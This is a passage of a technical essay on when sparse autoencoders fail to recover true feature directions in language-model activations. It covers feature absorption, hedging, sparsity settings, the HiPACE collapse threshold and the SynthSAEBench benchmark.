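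The theorem that does not assume random supports, which covers random-sign coefficients, requires every three columns to be active together occasionally. If the 65,536 columns were active independently, with 100 active on average, a given triple would appear about once in (65,536/100)³ ≈ 2.8 × 10⁸ tokens. An SAE's 500 million training tokens would then contain a given triple 1.8 times on average, and about 17% of triples would never occur. If only 1% of tokens had random supports and the adversary chose the rest, a given triple could be as rare as once in 28 billion tokens.

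Real triples vary much more than this. Features differ in frequency, and features from one topic appear together far more often than they would by chance. Some features never appear together. For example, no token is both "short" and "snake", so no triple containing both word features appears. This violates the condition but may be harmless, as it was for the three arrows.

Word counts in text are far from independent. Prieto and colleagues note that a small number of principal components captures much of the covariance in text data. If words occurred independently, the covariance matrix would be nearly diagonal and would lack this concentration. However, each of their samples covers a passage of 20 lines or paragraphs, so their data mainly reflect shared topics and don't show which features are active at the same token.

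### When one feature implies another

Strict implications cause a failure that Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named *feature absorption*. Let P be the column for the parent, "starts with S", and C the column for the child, "short". Suppose they are perpendicular unit vectors, and every coefficient is 0 or 1. The samples are then P and P + C. For any δ between 0 and 1,

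P + C = (1 − δ)P + (C + δP).

An SAE can therefore use the columns P and C + δP and still reconstruct both kinds of sample exactly. The sum of the codes for P + C falls from 2 to 2 − δ, so the sparsity penalty favours δ = 1. With δ = 1, the parent's unit is inactive whenever the child is active, and the child's column has absorbed the parent's direction.

Suppose the parent is active in 25% of samples and the child in 5%. Full absorption reduces the average sum of codes from 0.30 to 0.25. This calculation assumes the child's column can grow longer, which many SAEs don't allow. If the column's length is fixed at one, the sum still falls to about 0.27.

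Chanin and colleagues found the same solution by training an SAE with four units on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature was active only when another was, the SAE learned the absorbed solution for that pair and still recovered the other two.

They then looked for absorption in Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google, by asking it for the first letters of words. A single unit in one public SAE had an F1 score of 0.81 for identifying words that start with S. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.) This S unit was inactive on "short", while a unit specific to that word was active. The column of the "short" unit had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the direction for S, about a fifth of the S unit's. But the "short" unit was about five times as active as the S unit usually was,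 so it contributed a similar amount of that direction.

The model used this contribution. Switching off the "short" unit reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than switching off any other unit, and the effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues first removed the S direction from the unit's column. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where one absorbing unit clearly dominates and the main units are completely inactive.

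The samples P and P + C are not enough to show that the absorbed column is wrong, because a model whose true columns are P and P + C, with one active at a time, produces the same data. Additional assumptions could decide between the two models. If the strengths of parent and child varied independently over an interval, the samples containing both would fill a parallelogram with sides along P and C, and a learner that relied on this independence could recover C. Assuming this independence for language models would require evidence, since a parent and child may well strengthen together.

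Absorption also makes co-occurrence hard to measure with an SAE. In the toy model, the child feature is never active without the parent, but after full absorption their units are never active together. Counts of co-occurring units would therefore make the two features look mutually exclusive. A TopK rule can distort these counts further, because it limits how many units can be active at once.

#### When the implication has exceptions

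If the child appears without the parent even occasionally, the data determine the child's direction, because some samples lie exactly on the line through C. Chanin and colleagues tested this case by letting the child appear alone 5% of the time. The SAE still absorbed part of the parent. When both features were active with coefficient 1, the parent's code was only 0.67. The remaining error comes from the method, since the data are sufficient to determine the child's direction.

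Training leaves the SAE with some reconstruction error on the 5% of child samples because this lowers the penalty on the other 95%. More data with the same proportions would not change this. The semirandom algorithm avoids this problem because its guarantee doesn't depend on how rare the informative samples are, as long as there are enough of them.

### Correlation without implication

Weaker dependence can also mix columns when the SAE has too few units. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with one unit on two perpendicular features. When the features were independent, the unit learned the more common one exactly. The decoder's offset contained the other feature at a strength of 0.2, equal to that feature's frequency, because the coefficients are never negative.

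When the second feature was active only alongside the first, in a fifth of the samples containing the first, the unit learned a mixture with about a quarter as much of the second feature as of the first. Chanin and colleagues call this mixing *feature hedging*. Squared error alone explains the amount, because a single unit minimizes it by using the direction along which the samples have the largest average squared length. At these frequencies, that direction contains 0.24 times as much of the second feature as of the first.

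The effect was similar when the features were correlated but neither implied the other. In one experiment, the second feature was active in 20% of samples with the first and 10% of samples without it. The unit mixed the two features under a weak sparsity penalty but learned the first correctly under a strong one. When the features were negatively correlated, the unit learned a negative amount of the second feature, and a stronger penalty did not help. In both cases, an SAE with two units recovered both features, so correlation alone did not prevent recovery.

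Widening an SAE makes absorption worse but reduces hedging. To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 units to a trained SAE and continued training it on 250 million tokens. They also trained the original SAE on the same tokens without the new units, then compared the old columns in the two versions. If an old column had mixed in a feature that now had its own unit, it should have moved along the new unit's column. They subtracted the movement along 64 random directions as a baseline.

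In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with between 128 and 65,536 units, this measure fell steeply with width but never reached zero. The baseline may be too low, however, because it uses random directions. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and both the new columns and any changes to the old ones probably favour the high-variance directions, so some of the measured hedging could appear even if no columns had been mixed.

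#### Setting the sparsity too low

An SAE with enough units can still mix correlated features if too few units can be active at once. *Sparse but Wrong* shows this with five perpendicular features, each active 40% of the time, so two are active on average. The first feature is positively correlated with the other four, which are uncorrelated with each other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used a BatchTopK SAE, which fixes the average number of active units over a batch, so this number can be a fraction.

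With an average of 2, the SAE recovered all five features. With 1.8, it moved away from the correct dictionary even though it had started there, and each of the other four columns took on some of the first feature. With negative correlations, those four columns took on a negative amount of it.

This lowers the loss. In a larger model with 50 features and 11 active on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso allowed the SAE only 5 active units. The trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the true columns had 4.88. They also prove that when the number of units allowed is below the true sparsity, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the loss. A researcher who compares SAEs by reconstruction error at low sparsity would therefore reject the correct dictionary.

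Starting training with too many active units is safer than starting with too few. When training began with 20 active units and gradually came down to 11, the SAE learned the correct features. When it began with 2 and rose to 11, many columns stayed wrong. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest choosing the number of active units that minimizes the average overlap between columns. This worked in their toy models, and in Gemma-2-2B it agreed with the number at which SAE units best detected known concepts. But their toy features were perpendicular or nearly so. If the true columns of related concepts overlap, as the month and weekday directions suggest, minimizing overlap could give the wrong number.

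### Predicting when a family collapses

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, try to predict when a dictionary will represent a family of features by a single shared direction. They also call this absorption, although here the children disappear into the parent. Each child column is v + αrᵢ, where v is the shared direction and the rᵢ are perpendicular to v and to one another. Suppose k children are active. Using a column for each child gives no error and costs λk, where λ is the penalty per active unit. Using only v costs λ and leaves an error of α²k. The shared direction is cheaper when

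λ ≥ α²k/(k − 1).

The threshold is 2α² for two active children and about 1.1α² for ten, so families whose members often appear together should collapse more easily. The children in this model are active independently and collapse because their columns overlap, with a cosine similarity of 1/(1 + α²), so this failure concerns incoherence as well as co-occurrence.

A direct comparison of the two costs on simulated data matched the predicted threshold in all 30 settings, which mainly confirms the algebra. Trained TopK SAEs are a better test, and they switched near the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings.

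Zhang and colleagues registered a prediction about real SAEs in advance. They predicted that families of nouns with higher estimated thresholds would collapse less, meaning that their members would share the same most active unit less often. They tested this on 50 families from WordNet, a database of word meanings, using the public Pythia-160M SAE with 32 active units. The prediction required a rank correlation of −0.6 or lower between threshold and collapse, but they found +0.41. Two follow-up tests, one of them on the larger Pythia-410M, gave +0.12 and +0.49.

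They attribute the failure to family size. Small families have a higher estimated threshold, and their members are more likely to share a top unit by chance. After they corrected for the chance level, the correlations were close to zero, so the original test still did not support the theory.

Zhang and colleagues then developed a different measure, the extent to which SAE columns match a family's shared direction better than its individual members. They chose its details using the original families, then tested it unchanged on new ones. Controlling for family size, the measure's correlation with the threshold was −0.61 in layer 6 and −0.91 in layer 11. Families with randomly assigned members did not show these correlations. This is evidence of a regular pattern in the columns, but only weak evidence for the threshold formula. For a given family size, the estimated threshold depends only on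 α², so the result may just mean that tightly clustered families tend to have a column near their centre.

They also argue that hedging does not explain their results, because the encoder and decoder directions of the relevant units are closely aligned, with a median cosine of 0.94. This check cannot exclude hedging, because mixing in *Feature Hedging* affects the encoder and decoder in the same way, so hedging would also produce close alignment.

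### A benchmark with known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, combine many of these kinds of dependence in one artificial data set. It has 16,384 nearly perpendicular features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active per sample and nonnegative coefficients. Of the 16,384 features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees. A child can be active only if its parent is, and two children of the same parent are never active together. The features are also weakly correlated, and their frequencies range from 0.05% to 40%.

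Under these rules, no samples have random supports. The rules also prevent about 428,000 pairs of features in different branches of the same tree from occurring together. Around 7 billion triples, or about 1% of the total, never appear because they contain one of these pairs.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained several kinds of SAE with 4,096 units on 200 million samples. The best SAE reached an average F1 of about 0.88 at detecting the features its units matched. Linear classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. Stronger correlations slightly lowered the SAEs' F1 while improving their reconstruction. SAEs trained with matching pursuit reconstructed the data best but recovered the features poorly.

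Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the SAEs and their training are the bottleneck, since the data are sparse sums of fixed directions by construction. The classifiers, which were trained with labels, could read the features from the activations, but this doesn't show that unlabelled data determine the dictionary. The SAEs also had only a quarter as many units as there were features, which makes hedging likely. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this width because they expect real SAEs to be too narrow as well.

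Recovering a column and detecting when it is active are separate tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) therefore uses two scores on this data set, the average cosine between matched columns and the F1 of the units. Strict hierarchy is more likely to lower the first score. Peng and colleagues' theorem on parents and children suggests that a learner can sometimes detect when a child is active even if the child's direction is undetermined.

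### Impossible to recover, or only missed

If some method can recover the columns from the same data distribution, an SAE's failure to recover them is a fault of the SAE. By this standard, the first pattern in the table is the only one where the data don't determine the columns.

| Pattern | Do the data determine the directions? | What SAEs learned |
|---|---|---|
| Child never appears without its parent | Not the child's, without further assumptions about the coefficients | The child's column absorbed the parent's |
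| Child appears alone 5% of the time | Yes | Partial absorption |
| Correlated features, too few units | Yes | A mixture, but enough units recovered both |
| Correlated features, sparsity set too low | Yes | Mixtures, but the correct setting recovered all |
| Opposite features with independent supports | Yes | Some matching columns never active for their feature |

The last row comes from Bal's toy models, where no feature implies another. It shows that a silent unit alone does not establish absorption. The rows marked "yes" describe small models with perpendicular or otherwise simple columns, for which recovery is easy to verify. For a large overcomplete dictionary with correlated supports, the data may determine the columns, yet every known efficient algorithm may fail to find them.

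### Whether diverse text is enough

A possible defense of SAEs is that training text is so varied that nearly every feature sometimes appears without the features that usually accompany it. This is plausible for ordinary correlations. A feature active on one token in 10,000 is active 50,000 times in 500 million tokens. If a particular accompanying feature is missing 1% of those times, 500 samples separate the two.

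More varied text cannot separate features that are linked by spelling or definition. Whether a child feature can occur without its parent depends on what the child represents. A feature for snakes as animals may be active on "cobra", where the parent feature "starts with S" is not, but a feature for the word "snake" always occurs with that parent. Adding together the activations of unrelated tokens would create combinations that text never contains, such as "snake" with "short", but it would roughly double the number of active features, and every child would still occur with its parent.

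Researchers can count the separating contexts without an SAE by using properties visible in the text, such as first letters, languages or the names of cities and countries. For each parent-child pair, they would record how often the child appears without the parent. For a child of average frequency, this share is a rough upper limit on β, so a child that appears without its parent 1% of the time limits β to about 1%. The labels must be very accurate, because a classifier with 98% precision, the average for the linear classifiers on SynthSAEBench, could produce more false exceptions than real ones.

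These counts would describe the text, but the model's features might behave differently. For example, a model could activate "starts with S" only when spelling matters, so that feature would be absent from most contexts where "short" is present. Researchers would therefore also need to train a classifier on the activations to check whether the parent is present in each context they counted.

A training experiment could then show whether SAEs use the separating contexts. Researchers could train otherwise identical SAEs on text with these contexts removed, on ordinary text, and on text with many more of them. If the child's column moved towards a supervised estimate of the child's direction as the contexts became more common, their scarcity would be part of the problem. If absorption persisted even when the child appeared alone half the time, more diverse text would not help, and the SAE's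 loss or encoder would have to change.
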